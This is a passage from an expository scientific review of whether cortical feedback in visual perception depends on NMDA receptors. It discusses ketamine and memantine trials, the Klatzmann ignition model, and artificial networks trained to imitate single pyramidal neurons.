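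Anaesthetics may also disrupt feedback by making layer 5 pyramidal neurons fire in synchrony. Kordas describes single-cell imaging in mice, nine awake and eight under each anaesthetic, in which these neurons began to synchronise across wide stretches of cortex. Other types of neuron did not do so consistently. Neurons that all fire together cannot signal much about any particular object, so synchrony could damage feedback even if every synapse still worked. Suzuki and Larkum found uncoupled apical dendrites in this same class of neuron.

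Researchers looking for a mechanism common to all anaesthetics have tended to define anaesthesia by the loss of behaviour, such as a rat's failure to right itself. Ketamine fits that definition, but it differs from the other drugs when experience or contact with the environment is considered. In a randomised study of 160 healthy men that Kordas cites, metabolism in the thalamus differed between men who were connected to their surroundings and men who were disconnected. This was true under propofol, sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine, but not under S-ketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms. An effect that ketamine shares with all the other anaesthetics is therefore more likely to explain unresponsiveness than unconsciousness. Comparing xenon with ketamine is more useful, because both block NMDA receptors but only xenon seems to abolish experience.

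## NMDA-blocking drugs in human volunteers

The most direct human tests of the NMDA hypothesis come from the University of Amsterdam, where Lamme works. Researchers gave healthy volunteers ketamine or memantine in doses low enough to leave them awake, and measured how well the volunteers, or their visual cortex, combined the parts of a picture. In two trials, ketamine caused the kind of impairment the hypothesis predicts. The memantine trial was better designed to separate feedback from the feedforward sweep, but its result was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

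### Ketamine and texture discrimination

Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*, showed volunteers a grid of 17 by 17 short lines, all horizontal except for three diagonal ones, and asked whether those three formed a row or a column. No single line gives the answer, so the visual system has to group the three lines and separate them from the background, much as it does with Lamme's textured square. The volunteers also had to identify a letter in the centre of the screen, which kept their eyes there. A mask of random shapes followed the grid after a delay that shrank from 467 to 66 ms over the session.

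The analysis covered 16 people, who each attended two sessions two weeks apart. They received S-ketamine (0.15 mg per kilogram of body weight, then 0.1 mg per kilogram per hour) in one session and saline in the other. Neither they nor the experimenters were told which was which.

Ketamine made the volunteers worse at the texture task (F = 14.7, p = 0.002), but also at identifying the letter (F = 12.1, p = 0.004). With other known factors set aside, the drug explains 53% of the variation in texture scores and 48% in letter scores (partial eta squared, calculated from these figures), so both effects were large and about equally consistent. A direct comparison showed that ketamine impaired performance more on the texture task (p = 0.01).

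The letter task needs much less grouping, so ketamine must have done some harm that had little to do with combining features. Two-thirds of the volunteers said afterwards that their vision was less sharp, and a third found it hard to concentrate. All the volunteers realised in which session they had received ketamine. Meuwese and colleagues suggest that poor feature integration might have caused the blurred vision, but accept that blurred vision might instead have caused the poor scores.

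The impairment was about the same at every mask delay. The researchers took this as evidence that ketamine had not simply made a hard task harder. But it isn't evidence that ketamine disrupted feedback either. Masks seem to interrupt late processing, so a drug that slowed or weakened feedback might be expected to do most harm when the mask came early. Blurred vision, however, could do similar harm at every delay. With 16 people, the study was also a weak test for differences between delays.

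Impaired attention could also explain the result, since the lines were away from the centre of the screen. *Neurochemistry of Visual Attention*, a review, describes an experiment in which ketamine impaired voluntary shifts of attention to the side but not automatic ones. However, Meuwese and colleagues cite work in which people given a somewhat higher dose than theirs could still divide their attention between a sound and a picture.

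Results with other drugs suggest a weaker link to NMDA receptors. In an earlier masking study that Meuwese and colleagues discuss, the NMDA antagonist dextromethorphan had no effect on figure detection. Lorazepam, which strengthens inhibition through GABA-A receptors, impaired detection and changed the late part of the brain's electrical response while mostly sparing the early part. Dextromethorphan may have had no effect because of the dose, but the lorazepam result shows that a drug can produce the expected pattern without blocking NMDA receptors.

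An illusion can help distinguish a loss of context effects from general impairment, because losing the effect of context makes judgements more accurate. Schielke and Krekelberg (2021) tested two macaques this way in *N-methyl d-aspartate receptor hypofunction reduces visual contextual integration*. A striped patch looks fainter when a high-contrast pattern surrounds it. When the monkeys compared two identical patches, they chose the surrounded one as the stronger on only 25% of trials. After a low dose of ketamine, they chose it on 31.6%, closer to the 50% expected without the illusion.

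Random guessing would also move the figure towards 50%. But to produce the whole change, the monkeys would have had to guess on about a quarter of trials, which would have lowered their scores on the easiest comparisons by about 12 percentage points. Those scores fell by only 1.1 points. So ketamine can weaken an effect of context without making an animal generally worse at the task. However, the illusion probably comes from inhibition between neurons that respond to neighbouring parts of the image, and this inhibition may not need feedback.

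### Pictures before and after recognition

A Mooney image is a photograph turned into patches of pure black and white. Most people see only blotches until someone shows them the original, and then they recognise the object in the blotches. Van Loon and colleagues (2016), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Distorts Object Recognition by Reducing Feedback*, used functional MRI to compare the brain's response to the same Mooney image before and after people saw the greyscale original.

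After volunteers recognised a Mooney image, it produced a pattern of activity more like the grey photograph's than like the one it had produced before recognition. The average response fell, but the patterns for different images became easier to tell apart. Both changes appeared in early visual cortex and in a higher area that responds to objects, but ketamine disrupted them only in early visual cortex.

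The Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen lists what appears to be the same trial, a double-blind comparison of low-dose S-ketamine with a placebo in men aged 18 to 30. Before seeing the data, the researchers had already predicted that ketamine would spare the object areas and impair feedback.

The comparison is useful for studying feedback because the image on the retina doesn't change, so any difference in the response of early visual cortex must come from inside the brain. The volunteers probably still recognised the pictures under ketamine, since the object area continued to show the effects of recognition.

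But this trial does not isolate feedback either. Functional MRI tracks slow changes in blood flow, so it cannot separate feedback from the feedforward sweep. Recognising a Mooney image also leaves a lasting trace, which may need NMDA receptors. Ketamine could have prevented early visual cortex from learning something about the picture without affecting feedback. It could also have made activity there noisier, which would blur the patterns whatever their source.

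### Reading an illusory triangle from the EEG

In *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to measure feedforward, horizontal and feedback signals separately in the same people. They chose memantine because it has fewer side effects than ketamine.

Their stimulus was a version of the Kanizsa figure, in which three black discs each have a wedge missing, like Pac-Man. If the wedges face one another, people see a bright triangle whose edges are not physically there. The triangle is much larger than a V1 neuron's receptive field, and many researchers think that V1 responds to it only because of feedback. The figure also contained three white circles with short lines attached. The researchers could independently vary whether the triangle appeared, whether the lines were aligned (collinearity) and which way up the figure was. Turning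 it upside down changed whether one or two black discs were at the top, and so changed the local contrast there.

To find out when the brain distinguished each feature, they used decoding:

1. They recorded the EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from 64 electrodes while volunteers looked at the figures without an active drug.
2. For each feature, a program learned how to weight the electrodes so that their weighted sum was high when the feature was present and low when it was absent.
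3. They found the moment at which the program did best, and retrained it on the average signal around that moment, using only electrodes towards the back of the head.
4. They applied the program to recordings from the main experiment, with memantine or a placebo.

They scored the program by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the program gives a higher value to a random trial with the feature than to a random trial without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

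| Feature | Connections it is meant to track | Best decoding, experiments 1 and 2 | AUC lost to masking, experiments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | Feedforward | 86 and 86 ms | 0.012 and 0.010 |
| Collinearity | Horizontal | 242 and 297 ms | 0.026 and 0.015 |
| Illusory triangle | Feedback | 273 and 266 ms | 0.123 and 0.069 |

The local contrast signal is clearly distinct. It appears early and a mask barely affects it, as one would expect of the feedforward sweep. The timing does not separate horizontal connections from feedback, because the time windows for collinearity and the triangle overlap, and in the second experiment collinearity peaked later. Treating collinearity as horizontal and the triangle as feedback requires other evidence about how the brain processes such figures.

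Twenty-nine young men took part in the first experiment and 27 others in the second. Each man took 20 mg of memantine in one session and a placebo in another, under double-blind conditions. He did the main task four hours later, when the drug reached its highest level in the blood.

In the first experiment, the volunteers watched a rapid stream of red figures that contained two black targets, and said whether each target had formed an illusory triangle. A mask followed the second target on half the trials. The second target came either 200 to 300 ms or 900 ms after the first. At the short interval, people often miss the second target because the first still occupies their attention, an effect called the attentional blink.

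Only the triangle mattered for this task, so the volunteers had no reason to attend to the other features. The second experiment dealt with this by showing one figure at a time, with questions about local contrast, collinearity and the triangle in separate blocks.

### The opposite of the prediction

Memantine made the triangle easier to decode, although Noorman and colleagues had expected it to make the triangle, and perhaps collinearity, harder to decode. In the first experiment, the average improvement for the first target was about 0.77 of the standard deviation of the individual differences between sessions, calculated from the published t value. For the second target, it was about 0.51 when the target was unmasked and outside the attentional blink. In the second experiment, it was about 0.65 for unmasked triangles that the volunteers were judging.

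The effect was unlikely to be chance. For the first target, the data were about 100 times more probable if memantine affected triangle decoding than if it did not, whereas for local contrast they were about four times more probable if the drug had no effect. The drug's effect also differed significantly between features (p = 0.011), as a claim of selectivity requires. The program had learned from recordings made without an active drug, so memantine evidently made the usual pattern easier to detect rather than creating a new one.

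The second experiment weakened the claim that memantine selectively affects feedback, because the drug also had an overall effect on collinearity decoding. The results are better evidence for a difference between early and late processing than for one between horizontal connections and feedback. The triangle may also have been the late signal in which a small change was easiest to see, because the program decoded it better than collinearity to begin with.

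Memantine did not change how well the volunteers detected any of the features. Noorman and colleagues point out that the volunteers detected unmasked figures almost perfectly and masked ones in the first experiment very poorly, which left little room for an effect. But in the second experiment, the researchers adjusted the masks so that people got about 75% of triangles right. That left room for improvement, yet memantine improved neither perception nor decoding in that condition.

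It is also uncertain whether the effect depends on attention. In the first experiment, memantine's effect on the second target was significant only outside the attentional blink, and in the second experiment its effect was significant only when the triangle was relevant to the task. But the researchers found no significant interaction between memantine and either the attentional blink or task relevance, meaning that the effects did not differ significantly between conditions and may be about the same size. The interaction with masking was significant only in the second experiment, and the program decoded masked triangles so poorly that it might have missed an effect of memantine on them.

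An Amsterdam doctoral thesis on this work, *The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning* (2025), nevertheless describes the effects as limited to stimuli that were attended, relevant and unmasked. It concludes that human conscious perception depends on recurrent processing, which relies on NMDA receptors. The experiments don't support claims this strong, because they provide no evidence that attention is necessary, and a drug that leaves perception unchanged cannot show what perception depends on.

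### Why blocking NMDA receptors can raise activity

An NMDA antagonist may raise activity by weakening inhibitory neurons, as ifenprodil perhaps did in monkey V1. Suppose a pyramidal neuron gets 100 units of excitation and 60 of inhibition, for a net drive of 40. If NMDA receptors supply 20% of its excitation, a drug that blocks half of all NMDA current reduces that excitation to 90. If the inhibitory neurons also get 20% of their excitation through NMDA receptors, inhibition falls to 54 and the net drive to 36. But if they get 60%, inhibition falls to 42 and the net drive rises to 48. The same dose can therefore lower or raise activity, depending on which cells rely more on the receptor.

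Something like this may happen under ketamine. According to *Impaired Spatial Memory after Ketamine Administration in Chronic Low Doses*, low doses sharply increase glutamate release in parts of the rodent brain, which fits the hypothesis that ketamine acts preferentially on inhibitory neurons. *Contrasting roles for parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory neurons* ties one of ketamine's effects in mouse V1 to NMDA receptors on a class of fast-firing inhibitory cells. V1 normally responded 1.76 times as strongly to a familiar pattern as to a new one. Ketamine reduced this ratio to 0.96, and the ratio recovered after the drug wore off.

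In people, ketamine doesn't reliably weaken the earliest responses. The review *Effects of Subanesthetic Ketamine Administration on Visual and Auditory Event-Related Potentials* found only three studies of responses at around 100 ms. Ketamine strengthened the visual response in one study, left it unchanged in another, and strengthened the auditory response in the third.

Noorman and colleagues suggest that memantine and ketamine had opposite effects in Amsterdam because they reach different groups of NMDA receptors. Reduced inhibition alone would not explain the difference. Both drugs plug the channel, but with different strength and timing, and memantine seems to act strongly on receptors outside synapses, which are common on inhibitory neurons. In monkey V1, APV and ifenprodil also had opposite effects on the overall visual response, but both weakened figure-ground modulation. The monkey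 result is therefore a better precedent for opposite effects on response strength than for opposite effects on feedback.

The difference may have little to do with NMDA receptors. Memantine also blocks several kinds of acetylcholine receptor and one kind of serotonin receptor, while ketamine acts on other serotonin receptors and on dopamine receptors. No one in the Amsterdam experiments received a drug that shared memantine's other actions but didn't block NMDA receptors, so the trials can't rule this out.

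Alternatively, memantine may have made the signal less variable without strengthening it. If the program's values follow a bell curve with the same spread whether or not the triangle is present, the AUC depends only on the distance between the two averages divided by the spread. When the distance equals one standard deviation, the AUC is 0.76. Increasing the distance by 11% or reducing the spread by 10% would raise it to 0.78, so better decoding alone does not show that memantine strengthened feedback.

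Noorman and colleagues propose that memantine may lower variability by acting on inhibitory neurons and so raising acetylcholine, which can increase firing in monkeys and make it more consistent. But Herrero's experiment in monkey V1 suggests that blocking the receptor directly has the opposite effect, since APV stopped attention from making responses more consistent. Neither lower variability nor reduced inhibition explains why memantine didn't make local contrast easier to decode, unless the drug's effect is confined to later activity or is too small to detect in the early signal.

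The journal eLife published other objections from reviewers with the paper. One reviewer asked whether memantine had changed perceptual learning. Noorman and colleagues replied that the volunteers had practised for more than a thousand trials beforehand and that half of them took memantine first. When they divided the sessions into four parts, memantine made no significant difference to how detection of the triangle changed over time. Another reviewer suggested that memantine might have altered how electrical activity adds up at the scalp, without changing the information that neurons carry. The researchers replied that in their earlier work this kind of decoding had closely followed what people could see. That makes the objection less likely to be right, but in the memantine experiments themselves decoding did not follow perception.

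### Ketamine and memantine in hearing

Ketamine and memantine also have opposite effects on the mismatch response, an EEG signal that appears when an unexpected sound interrupts a series of identical ones. Noorman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which ketamine reduced the response and several studies in which a single dose of memantine enhanced it.

The visual trials of ketamine measured texture discrimination and patterns of blood flow, while the memantine trial decoded the EEG, so the difference in measures alone might have produced the contradiction. In the hearing studies, the two drugs changed the same kind of signal in opposite directions, which makes it more likely that the drugs themselves differ in how they affect sensory processing.

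If so, their shared ability to block NMDA receptors can't by itself explain either result. At least one of the effects must depend on which NMDA receptors the drug reaches, how much current it blocks, or what else it acts on. Memantine doesn't always help, and it has impaired some forms of learning, including eyeblink conditioning.

### What an effect in the wrong direction supports

The memantine result counts against the simplest version of the NMDA hypothesis, in which less NMDA current always means weaker feedback. The result could still fit a less simple version if memantine acted mainly on inhibitory neurons and so reduced inhibition. But feedback has more effect on a less inhibited neuron whichever receptors the feedback uses, so the triangle signal could have grown even if feedback arrived entirely through AMPA receptors.

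The drug left the response at 86 ms alone but changed the response some 200 ms later, so it must have acted on something that the later response depends on more. This still supports the view that the two stages differ in their chemistry or in the circuits they involve. It does not establish that the difference lies at feedback synapses. The paper's title refers to a "causal role of the NMDA receptor", which a drug with several targets cannot establish.

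The ketamine results went in the predicted direction, but the measures depend on many processes besides feedback, and the drug blurred many volunteers' vision. The results are modest evidence that NMDA receptors help people combine visual features. They do not negate the memantine result, and neither drug has been shown to stop people consciously seeing a figure by weakening feedback.

Judging from the human trials, an emulation would probably need more than a single setting for "NMDA strength" to predict how a brain responds to these drugs. It would need to represent which cells have the receptors, and perhaps whether the receptors are inside or outside synapses. But an emulation could get a drug response wrong and still reproduce the feedback of an undrugged brain.

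## What computer models show about receptor kinetics

A drug reaches many receptors in many kinds of cell at once, but in a computer model researchers can change the decay time of one receptor, or remove its magnesium block, without changing anything else. The result is only as reliable as the rest of the model, though, and most models that include receptors were built to explain something other than figure-ground modulation.

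### Feedback spikes every 50 milliseconds

Suppose a neuron in a higher area fires 20 times a second, so its feedback arrives at a V1 synapse every 50 ms. Each spike adds one unit of current, which decays exponentially with a time constant τ. The fraction that remains when the next spike arrives is exp(−50/τ). For an AMPA current with τ = 5 ms, that is exp(−10), or less than 0.01%. For an NMDA current with τ = 100 ms, it is exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

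Each NMDA response therefore starts on top of what is left of the earlier ones. After many spikes, the current just after a spike is

1 + 0.61 + 0.61² + … = 1/(1 − 0.61)

or about 2.5 times a single response, and it never drops below about 1.5. The AMPA current is close to zero for most of each interval.

If the V1 neuron also excites the higher neuron, the two can keep each other active after the stimulus has gone. With AMPA receptors alone, neither neuron stays near its firing threshold between spikes, and a missed spike can end the activity. An NMDA current lasts long enough to keep both neurons near threshold from one spike to the next.

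But a real neuron has many inputs. If 100 feedback axons each fire 20 times a second, evenly staggered, a spike arrives every 0.5 ms, and even the AMPA current stays between about 9.5 and 10.5 units. The average NMDA current is still 20 times larger because each response lasts 20 times longer, but a generic connection could make up for that by being 20 times stronger. The build-up at one synapse is therefore not enough to show that a loop needs slow receptors.

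Slow receptors have another advantage that extra strength cannot provide. Let g be the loop gain, the fraction of the activity that returns after one trip round the loop. If the synaptic current, which decays with time constant τ, is the slowest step, activity in the loop fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − g). The table shows the gain needed to extend this to 500 ms and the effect of a small error in that gain.

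| | AMPA (τ = 5 ms) | NMDA (τ = 100 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain needed for 500 ms | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Time constant if the gain is 2% too low | 168 ms | 463 ms |
| Time constant if the gain is 2% too high | None: activity grows until something else stops it | 543 ms |

A loop of fast synapses can hold a signal for half a second only if its gain is almost exactly right, while a loop of slow synapses tolerates some error in the gain.

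Inhibition can destabilize fast feedback loops. The inhibitory currents in these models last 5 to 8 ms, while AMPA currents last 2 or 3 ms. Excitation that returns through AMPA receptors can surge before inhibition counters it, and the late inhibition can then silence the network. This sort of instability led theorists to expect that NMDA receptors support memory activity in prefrontal cortex.

### Ignition in a model of 40 cortical areas

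Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to assign AMPA and NMDA receptors to feedforward and feedback pathways, in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*. They built their model to explain a prediction of global workspace theory, one of the main rivals to Lamme's. According to workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when a widespread network, much of it in frontal and parietal cortex, suddenly becomes active and broadcasts information about the stimulus to the rest of the brain. Supporters call this sudden activation ignition. In earlier simulations by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, described in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020), activity spread up through four levels of cortex over AMPA connections, and feedback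 that the modellers assumed to use NMDA receptors then ignited the network.

Klatzmann and colleagues replaced the four levels with 40 areas of macaque cortex. Each area has two groups of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, and the simulation tracks each group's average firing rate. Connection strengths come from experiments in which researchers injected a tracer into one area and counted the labelled cells in the areas that project to it. Feedforward axons come mostly from cells in the upper layers, so the share of labelled cells there indicates how feedforward a pathway is. That share is 72% for the pathway from V1 to V2 and 4% for one from parietal cortex back to V2. The model divides each pathway into feedforward and feedback components in these proportions.

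The simulated task was to detect a faint stimulus, represented by a 50 ms pulse of current into V1. V1's response grew roughly in proportion to the current and soon died away. In frontal and parietal areas, activity either jumped to about 40 spikes per second at around 200 ms and stayed there, or fell back close to its resting level. The same stimulus could produce either outcome, depending only on random noise.

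A simplified circuit with one excitatory and one inhibitory group explains why there is no middle outcome. At rest, the circuit has two stable states, one with low activity and one with high activity, separated by an unstable point that acts as a threshold. The stimulus removes the low state, so activity climbs. The low state returns when the stimulus ends. If activity has passed the threshold by then, it continues to the high state; otherwise it falls back. A stronger stimulus makes activity climb faster, so it passes the threshold more often.

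### What happens when the receptor mix changes

Klatzmann and colleagues did not know which receptors real pathways use, so they varied the mix of receptors and looked for settings that reproduced recordings from monkeys. They also varied whether each component excited excitatory or inhibitory neurons. The simulations fell into three groups. In the first, activity died away everywhere, and in the second, it persisted everywhere, including in V1. In the third, it persisted in association areas but died away in V1, which is the pattern they took to be realistic.

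The third pattern appeared only when the feedforward components excited mainly excitatory neurons through AMPA receptors, and the feedback components reached both excitatory and inhibitory neurons with a larger contribution from NMDA receptors. Similar settings gave realistic ignition times of 130 to 200 ms. The researchers attribute this to fast feedforward excitation, which travels up the hierarchy before inhibition can suppress it.

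In most of the simulations, NMDA receptors make up none of the receptors in feedforward components, 80% in feedback components and 91% in connections within an area. Feedback still carries a large AMPA current, because each AMPA receptor in the model passes ten times as much current as an NMDA receptor. When the researchers activated only the feedback pathway from parietal cortex to V2, the AMPA current peaked at more than five times the height of the NMDA current. However, the AMPA current had a decay time of 2 ms, against 60 ms for NMDA. If the AMPA peak were five times higher, the NMDA current would still deliver about six times as much charge because it lasts 30 times longer.

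The receptors within each area mattered at least as much as those between areas. When NMDA receptors made up only 20% of the local mix, the frontal and parietal neurons fired at an impossible average of 173 spikes per second. At 80% they fired at about 40. At 100% the two stable states disappeared, so some fast excitation helped start the sustained activity.

The model's equations suggest why NMDA receptors keep the firing rate down. Slow channels spend more of their time open, and a channel that is already open cannot open again. At 40 spikes per second, about 75% of the model's NMDA channels are open in the steady state, so raising the rate to 173 spikes per second increases their current by only 23%. Over the same range, the AMPA current almost triples. In a loop of AMPA synapses, excitation therefore keeps growing with the firing rate well after it would have levelled off in a loop of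 NMDA synapses.

In a different kind of model, the effect of altering NMDA currents depends on the state of the network. *A prefrontal network model operating near steady and oscillatory states* reports that changing the NMDA conductance strongly affected how closely neurons fired together when the network was near the boundary between unsynchronised and synchronised firing, but had almost no effect far from it. A modeller could therefore conclude that NMDA receptors are crucial or that they hardly matter, depending on the model's other settings.

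### Comparing the model with a receptor map

In the settings that gave realistic ignition, NMDA receptors made up a smaller share of the total in areas higher up the hierarchy (r = −0.71), because low areas receive most of the NMDA-rich feedback. The settings that gave persistent activity everywhere, or nowhere, produced the opposite gradient. The gradient in real cortex could therefore help to decide between these settings.

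The receptor measurements came from autoradiography. Researchers soak thin slices of frozen brain in a radioactive compound that binds to one type of receptor, then lay them against film. Darker film indicates more receptors. Across 109 regions of macaque cortex, both NMDA and AMPA receptors became more numerous per neuron towards the top of the hierarchy, but AMPA receptors increased faster, so the NMDA share fell. The model had predicted this fall, and the correlation was strong (r = −0.81).

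This is a real success, because the prediction runs against a common expectation that prefrontal cortex would have a larger share of NMDA receptors, which seem especially important for memory activity there. The result was not a complete surprise, since Klatzmann and colleagues cite earlier studies of human tissue that had found a gradient in the same direction.

The map doesn't show which pathways use which receptors. The film records every receptor that binds the compound, whether at a feedback synapse, a feedforward synapse, a local connection or an inhibitory neuron, and the researchers averaged it over all the layers. Many arrangements of receptors could add up to the same gradient. When the researchers rebuilt the model to match the measured densities, it still ignited. However, they changed only the receptors within areas and kept the earlier AMPA-rich feedforward and NMDA-rich feedback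 components, so this simulation could not test whether those pathways differ in that way.

They accept that the pathway-specific mix still has to be measured, and say that different proportions at real synapses would disprove their mechanism. The rodent evidence is not encouraging so far. Feedforward and feedback synapses in mouse visual cortex look similar, and only the olfactory recordings found the difference the model predicts.

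It is also uncertain how much of this comes from the receptors and how much from the target the researchers set. They asked which receptor mix would reproduce ignition in a model without cortical layers, different classes of inhibitory neuron, delays along axons or structures below the cortex. A model with one of these added might produce the same behaviour with a different mix. Researchers can also disagree about what counts as success. Mashour and colleagues say that a 2018 model by Joglekar and others confirmed that ignition emerges in a network with connections in both directions, provided local inhibition balances the feedforward signal. Klatzmann and colleagues say that large-scale models of this kind, including Joglekar's, did not capture the late sustained activity.

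For recurrent processing theory, the bigger difficulty is that the simulation leaves out figure-ground modulation, the signal Lamme cares about. The simulated stimulus has no figure or background, and V1's activity is nearly the same whether the stimulus is detected or missed. In Supèr's experiment, by contrast, the late part of the V1 response was absent when monkeys missed the figure. Figure-ground modulation is extra firing, but feedback in the model has a slight inhibitory effect overall. If Lamme is right, ignition explains how people become able to report what they see, and the receptors that support it may differ from those that support seeing.

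### Imitating a single cortical neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) used simulation to study how much NMDA receptors add to the behaviour of one neuron. They took an existing model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal neuron, with its branching dendrites and a dozen kinds of ion channel, fed it random spikes at synapses all over the dendrites, and recorded its output. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the incoming spikes alone, the milliseconds in which the neuron would fire. If a small network can do this, the neuron's response must be fairly simple.

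They also did this for an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simplified model that sums its inputs at a single point and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The table gives the AUC for each network's predictions, where 1 is perfect.

| Simulated neuron | Network that imitated it well | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
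| Layer 5 neuron with NMDA receptors | Seven layers of 128 channels | 0.991 |

*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the published version of the work, reports that a network needs five to eight layers to match the full neuron. When the NMDA receptors were removed, one hidden layer was again enough. The neuron kept its branching shape and all its other channels, so most of the extra difficulty came from the NMDA receptors.

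After Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, the networks' weights for synapses on the apical tuft were close to zero. Input to the tuft had almost no effect on when the neuron fired, even though the neuron could still produce calcium spikes. With NMDA receptors, tuft input had a clear effect. Since many feedback axons end on the tuft, a neuron without NMDA receptors might receive feedback there and barely respond to it. This agrees with the idea that NMDA spikes carry distant inputs towards the cell body.

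Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of the network an upper bound, because a better kind of network might do the same job with fewer parts. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues soon designed one that did, which they described in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). They built their artificial neuron, the ELM neuron, around two features they thought a cortical neuron would need. It has internal memory units whose values decay slowly, and it combines its inputs non-linearly before they reach those units, but it has no receptor types.

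The earlier network needed about 10 million adjustable parameters to imitate the layer 5 neuron. The ELM neuron needed about 53,000, and a version that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, needed about 8,000. When Spieler and colleagues simplified the ELM neuron's non-linear step, its predictions got much worse. The model also needed around 20 memory units, but these could all have the same time constant of about 25 ms. That is well below the 70 ms decay of the NMDA current in the layer 5 neuron, so the memory units do not correspond to NMDA receptors. The trained model as a whole reproduced the receptors' effects without any part that corresponds to one.

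Researchers can also connect these compact substitutes for detailed neurons into recurrent networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) describes networks of ELM neurons in which a fixed share of each neuron's synapses receives recurrent input.

Emulating a human brain may be harder than studies of rat neurons suggest. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* found that human pyramidal neurons were considerably harder to imitate than rat ones, partly because of the size and branching of their dendrites and partly because of the density and non-linearity of their NMDA receptors. According to Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs* page, the researchers trained a three-layer network of fixed size on each of 24 neuron models and gave a neuron a higher complexity score if the network predicted it less accurately.

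These results all describe what a neuron can do with random input, but they don't show how much of that capacity the visual cortex uses. The comparison in the table also removed two properties at once, because taking out the NMDA receptors eliminated both slow and voltage-dependent excitatory currents. Researchers could test which property matters more by giving the neuron either an AMPA receptor that decays over 70 ms or an NMDA receptor that decays over 3 ms, then comparing how large a network each version requires.

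### Figure and border signals without receptor types

Models without NMDA receptors can still produce figure-ground modulation, which suggests that feedback does not need these receptors in order to work at all. Pieter Roelfsema's model in *Figure-ground segregation in a recurrent network architecture* (2002) separates textured figures from their background with ordinary units and connections. Its two tasks call for opposite wiring. Units that respond to the same texture should inhibit one another to find a boundary, so that activity stands out where the texture changes, but they should excite one another to group a region. The model assigns these tasks to different layers of a single network and reproduces both signals that Lamme found in V1, one at the edges of the textured square and the other across its surface.

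*Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, by Supèr, Romeo and Keil, presents another model without feedback. This is the surround-inhibition model that Arall and colleagues describe. It also signals which side of a border the figure is on.

Many neurons in V2 carry that last signal, called border ownership. The same vertical edge might be the left side of one square or the right side of another, and these neurons fire more in one case than in the other, although the edge in the receptive field is identical. Wagatsuma and Sakai (2017), in *Modeling the Time-Course of Responses for the Border Ownership Selectivity*, simulated them with firing rates and no receptor types. Each model neuron in V2 has a region on one side of its receptive field where contrast raises its response, and a region on the other side where contrast lowers it. Its input is

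O₁ × (O₁ + O₂)

where O₁ is the response to the edge itself and O₂ is the raising contrast minus the lowering contrast. If O₁ is 1, a figure on the preferred side might make O₂ equal to 0.5 and give an input of 1.5, while a figure on the other side would give 0.5. With no edge in the receptive field, O₁ is zero and so is the input, whatever surrounds it. The surroundings change the response but cannot start one, which is the behaviour that makes NMDA receptors attractive as a mechanism for feedback. Here a multiplication does the job, and the signals from the surroundings are feedforward.

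The model does contain feedback, from parietal cortex to V1, where it raises the response to contrast at an attended place. This let Wagatsuma and Sakai reproduce the way attention speeds people's reactions. They also reproduced the timing of V2 neurons' signals, which change quickly when a square flips to the other side of the edge but fade slowly when an edge with no clear owner replaces the square.

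However, the model's signal faded too quickly. Real neurons kept signalling the old owner over the next second, several times longer than the simulated ones. This is the clearest failure in these simpler models that slow receptors might fix, but an NMDA current could not do it alone. With a time constant of 100 ms, less than 0.01% of the current is left after a second. The signal would have to circulate in a loop or depend on some other slow process. By the loop formula above, the model neurons would need a gain of 0.98 to extend their time constant from 10 ms to 500 ms. With NMDA synapses, a gain of 0.80 would be enough.

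When two V2 neurons both favour the side on which an object lies, their spikes are more closely synchronised if the object spans both receptive fields. Attending to the object makes both neurons fire more but reduces the synchrony. *Analysis of spiking synchrony in visual cortex* (Wagatsuma, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reproduced both effects in a model whose spiking neurons receive visual input through AMPA receptors and feedback through NMDA receptors. The feedback comes from two kinds of hypothetical grouping cell. One kind represents whole objects, and the other serves spatial attention and acts on all the border-ownership neurons in a region, whatever the region contains. In the simulation, an object spanning both receptive fields raised the neurons' firing from 9.4 to 18.2 spikes per second and their synchrony from 1.13 to 1.39 coincidences per second. Attention raised firing further to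 26.5 but lowered synchrony to 1.21.

This shows that NMDA feedback could produce the pattern, but it isn't independent evidence that real feedback uses NMDA receptors, because Wagatsuma and colleagues took that assumption partly from the experiment by Self and colleagues in monkey V1. They also chose the firing rates of the grouping cells. *Disinhibitory circuit mediated by connections from vasoactive intestinal polypeptide to somatostatin interneurons* describes a later model that explains the fall in synchrony through inhibitory neurons. In that model, feedback excites one class of inhibitory neuron, which inhibits the somatostatin neurons and so releases the cells that the somatostatin neurons would otherwise inhibit.

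A model without receptor types has nothing for APV, CNQX or ifenprodil to block, so it can't reproduce the drug experiments in monkeys. It can only show that the modulation itself does not require receptors with particular properties.

### Slow, voltage-dependent dynamics without a receptor

These models show why we need to distinguish the claim that cortical feedback depends on slow currents that grow when the receiving neuron is already active from the claim that it depends on NMDA receptors. The two claims may be nearly equivalent in a living brain, because NMDA receptors are a major source of such currents. But a simulation could produce the same currents without modeling the receptors themselves.

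The NMDA current in Klatzmann's model decays slowly and has a limit on how many channels can open, but it has no magnesium block, so it does not depend on the receiving neuron's voltage. Calling it "slow excitation" would not change any of the results. The model is therefore evidence that ignition in such a network benefits from a mixture of fast and slow excitation, but not that the voltage dependence of NMDA receptors is important.

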